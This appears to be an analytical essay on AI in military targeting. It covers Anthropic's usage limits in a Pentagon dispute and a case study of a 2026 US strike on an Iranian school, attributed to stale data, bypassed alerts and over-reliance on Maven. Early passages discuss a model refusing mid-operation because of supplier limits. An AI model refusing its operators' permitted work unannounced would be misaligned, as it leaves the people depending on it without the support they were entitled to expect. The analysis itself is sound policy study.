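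A supplier has less claim to special knowledge of whether an operation is wise or how much surveillance a country should permit. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can question it, but citizens have no similar power over a company's executives. If a few companies supply the best models, their usage policies could amount to national policy that nobody elected them to make. Anthropic could reply that refusing to sell a service isn't the same as governing, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. This reply is stronger when good alternatives exist.

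The danger of a supplier's limit also depends on how the supplier enforces it. Katsas worried that a defence system might "fail to engage" because of restrictions in the model. A refusal would usually just delay a planned strike on a warehouse, but an air-defence crew with forty seconds to stop a missile could die because of one, with no time to call the supplier. A limit is therefore easiest to defend when the customer knows about it before signing, can test it, and has time to move to another system, none of which is true of a hidden refusal in the middle of an operation.

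The Pentagon could have dealt with most of this risk by not buying Claude for tasks near the limits. Designating the company a security risk goes further by discouraging other suppliers from admitting what their models can't do, which commanders most need to know when an act is irreversible. The Pentagon could argue that refusing to buy directly might not keep the restrictions out of its systems, because contractors often use other companies' models in their own products. That would justify telling contractors which models to avoid in particular systems, but not barring them from unrelated business with the supplier.

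### Whether supplier limits reach decision support

Katsas described an autonomous use of Claude in which it identifies a target, determines that the conditions for attacking are met, and launches a strike. If Claude did only the first two and an officer launched the strike, Claude would be providing decision support, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not obviously apply. Amodei said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Claude's reported use in Maven, which continued during the dispute, is consistent with the limit not covering decision support.

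Even if Anthropic had won completely, a commander could therefore still have spent a few seconds checking each target on a list that Claude had helped prepare, then approved the list. OpenAI's published clause covers high-stakes decisions that require human approval, but an officer's signature might satisfy it. Google's reported wording comes closer to covering this case because it mentions target selection.

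A supplier could set a stricter condition, such as requiring an analyst to examine and record evidence other than the model's output before each attack. But a company that can't see the military's requests couldn't tell whether the analyst had done so, and secrecy would probably prevent an outside audit. The military can check this from its own records if it has enough staff to read them.

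## The Minab school strike as a test case

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site was on a target list that military staff had prepared with AI software and senior officers had approved. The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March but had apparently not published its findings by early December, so much of the available information comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

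### What evidence outside the Pentagon establishes

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between them to 2013–2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a later investigation published by the Los Angeles Times and apparently conducted by Bloomberg, dates the last walls and separate entrances to 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. Air Force Times also reports that Reuters found the school had its own website and was active on social media.

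Journalists traced the attack to the United States within two weeks. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images and verified videos to show that a precision strike hit the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault.

The number of missiles is less certain. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported two cruise missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says three missiles struck the compound. In July, the Associated Press (2026) still listed the number of munitions as unknown.

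Death tolls differ too. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a pregnant teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Livingstone gives at least 168 as the total death toll, so some reports may have confused the number of children with the total. The UN's and the prosecutor's figures are close, but the Associated Press could find no complete list of the dead.

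### What Maven and Claude do

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven in the war to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

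Maven depends on records that other people maintain. If a record describes a building as an IRGC naval facility, software that prioritizes naval facilities will rank the building highly, regardless of what it contains now. The ranking can therefore be disastrous even when it follows correctly from the record.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told the New York Times that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The disagreement may partly be about wording, because a point of interest can become a target as soon as an officer adds it to a list.

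Nobody has published evidence that Claude produced any output about the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the attack may not have involved the part of Maven that uses Claude. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role.

### What unnamed officials say about the inquiry

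The officials' account begins in 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the main targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

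In February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. Analysts updated records for mobile and high-threat sites first, and fixed sites such as the one in Minab remained largely unverified (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

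Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used this outdated information to produce target coordinates. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven as an IRGC facility, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes.

CNN's sources say the platform for developing targets contained alerts that staff needed to verify old intelligence again. Adding a target to a strike list also required a senior officer's approval, according to Harici. Two sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack.

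Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed proposed targets. Confidence that the Minab site was military remained high throughout. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the military refilled "a handful" of those posts for the Iran campaign, so the team may have been slightly larger by then.

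The Los Angeles Times article quotes people directly involved in the inquiry, and CNN appears to have separate sources. Both describe outdated records and a warning about the site that never reached the main database, so those points are fairly well supported. Many other articles repeat one of these two investigations, so they add little independent confirmation. The sources may want to protect themselves or their departments, and outsiders can't compare their statements with the inquiry's report.

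### What remains in dispute

Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blame people and old data. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Washington Post (2026) described the strike as a probable intelligence error.

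Officials involved in the inquiry, however, said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Both accounts could be right, because people can rely too much on software that works as its maker promised. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said users often come to expect such tools to do things the contracts don't promise.

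The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school (NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*). This is also puzzling, because an image that old would date from about 2019, when the football pitch and play markings were already there. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show them, or the person looking at it may not have recognised what they meant. A newer image would have helped if the one used was too old to show the pitch and markings, but perhaps not if the person looking didn't recognise their meaning.

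Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. His account differs from the reports of a naval base next door and a mistaken record. Even if missiles were nearby, the school would not automatically have been a lawful target, and commanders would have had to weigh the harm to the children inside. President Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible, and he suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

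### The cost of checking and of waiting

Maven saved staff time in compiling the target list and matching targets to the operation's aims. None of the accounts suggests that it also checked whether the old records were still accurate. In principle, staff could have used the time saved to check them.

Suppose an analyst needed twenty minutes to compare a site with recent satellite images and search for its name online. Checking 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 analysts. Even if the school were the only mistake they found, the checks would take about two hours of work for each person killed there. Checking only the fixed sites with old records would take less time.

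War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That probably understates the time available, because staff assessed the sites over several days and could work in parallel. Ten teams working twelve hours a day for three days would have had almost 22 minutes per site, enough for the twenty-minute check but little else.

Planners had a reason to hurry, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. If the building had been a headquarters, its officers might have left after the first explosions elsewhere, so delaying this strike could have reduced its military value. But the image that would have raised doubts had existed since 2018, so Centcom could have looked for it before the war began, and nobody needed to watch the site for two days.

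If analysts couldn't check every site in time, commanders could have left the unchecked ones off the first day's list, since the building would still have been there the next day. In the arms depot example, an irreversible attack needed a 97% chance of being right when waiting would do only modest harm. A ten-year-old label with a warning attached could hardly justify that much confidence.

### What staff knew about reliability

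No published figure shows how often Maven recommends the wrong target. Its test scores for recognising objects in images wouldn't measure the risk of the known error in this case, which was in the record of the building's use.

Plenty of evidence showed that such records could be unreliable. The Decoder reported that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or twenty years old, and congressional auditors criticised the targeting database in 2020. The officers preparing for this war could see the same problem in the platform's alerts.

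The staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence were trusting it to do a specific job, which Jacovi and Miller would call the contract. Nothing published indicates that Palantir had agreed that Maven would do this job or that anyone had tested Maven on it. It may have been reasonable to rely on Maven to organise the list, but given what commanders could have known at the time, it was not reasonable to treat its recommendation as evidence that the site was still military.

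### Whether reviewers had independent information

The Minab target went through more stages of human review than many AI outputs do, but extra reviewers add little if they all rely on one old record.

Reports differ on how much reason the reviewers had to be suspicious. Semafor reported that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old satellite photos with current ones. CNN's sources say that senior officers had received warnings. A lawyer late in the process may have seen only a description of an IRGC facility that expressed no doubt, even if a commander earlier on had seen that the record needed checking. A warning about old data was a reason to find out what was at the site, even though it didn't reveal that the site was a school.

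Civilian-harm specialists might have supplied separate evidence, since they map where civilians live and gather. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre had also prioritised updating the list of sites the military must not attack, according to a former employee in Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. The officials were unsure whether a review by Centcom's team would have raised doubts about the school. It would have done so only if the team had used sources other than the targeting database.

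### Who has had to answer for the strike

No official has publicly had to explain why Centcom approved the target. Centcom received the inquiry's findings in April. Cohen's sources said Centcom then "locked down" the information from interviews, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The sources also said that leaders had not ordered a standard third-stage review, in which intelligence analysts examine everything known about a strike. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years.

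In October, advisers to Hegseth said the Pentagon would hold back the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline may achieve little while the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) released a letter asking why the analyst's concerns were ignored and what procedures exist for reviewing a target after someone raises doubts.

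The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute goes further, arguing that the failure was so obvious it would be hard to deny that the people choosing targets had at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

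These findings don't amount to a conviction, and a commander who ignored a general warning may not have known that children were in the building. The International Criminal Court has no obvious way to try the case, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. The United States' responsibility as a state is easier to establish, because the missiles were American and the site was a school.

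If the officials' account is right, the commanders who dismissed the alerts have the most to explain. But the people who left the databases unconnected and those who demanded 1,000 targets in a day also made the mistake more likely. Blaming Maven alone would protect all of them, while singling out one analyst or targeting officer would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

### The same old data without AI

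If Centcom had prepared the list by hand from the same database, staff would still have found the Minab site listed as an IRGC facility, and the 2019 note would still have been in a separate system. The work might have taken hours longer, but the extra time would not necessarily have led anyone to look at the school.

A similar mistake happened in May 1999, long before Maven existed, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to check for protected sites still listed the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target beforehand, but the attack went ahead.

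AI could still have made the Minab strike more likely. According to CSIS, Maven helped raise the number of targets in a day tenfold, and the school might not have been on a list of only 100. But the IRGC's navy was one of Centcom's highest priorities, so a shorter list might have included the site anyway. Nobody can tell which is more likely without the records of how planners ranked the site.

### The same AI with mandatory vetting and current images

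Suppose Centcom used Maven in the same way, but the software would not add a fixed site to the strike list until an analyst had examined a recent image and recorded what the building was used for. The football pitch, play markings and separate entrance would probably have raised doubts, and the analyst could have found the school's website with a quick search. If the analyst could also block the target, this process would very probably have prevented the strike.

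Mandatory vetting with the old imagery would have been a much weaker safeguard. Vetting is already an optional step in military doctrine, but it is unclear whether Centcom vetted this site. One former official told reporters that skipping that step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If Centcom did vet the site, making vetting mandatory would have changed nothing unless the rule also required better evidence.

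Current images would not solve every case either. A clinic in a former barracks may look almost the same from above, and a basement full of displaced families may not be visible. Careful vetting also needs trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. To vet targets carefully with too few analysts, Centcom would have had to attack fewer sites on the first day.

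AI could have done some of this checking. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might rule the target out. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many mistakes they had found or missed. War on the Rocks similarly proposes an AI that continually challenges recommended targets. Such a system could have caught the Minab error with access to the 2019 note, recent images or a public map. With only the old database, it would probably have missed the error.

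### What can be inferred about AI targeting

Human approval did not make reliance on the list safe. In March, Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision about Minab. If so, the people who approved the strike had the wrong information, had too little time or ignored a warning.

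The strike can't be used to estimate how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong, since people have studied it closely because it was a disaster. If the school had been the only mistake among 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1%, which might look excellent in a test report. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets were wrong. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to consider another American attack that day a war crime as well, but that finding doesn't establish whether AI contributed to the attack.

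Published evidence also does not establish how much Maven's recommendation influenced this approval. Investigators could check the software's logs, which may show what Maven displayed about the site, how highly it ranked the site and how long each reviewer had the file open. They could also compare the Minab file with files for other fixed sites with old records. If officers rejected some of those sites despite a high ranking, Maven's influence was probably limited. If they approved nearly all of them within seconds, the formal human decision may have added very little.
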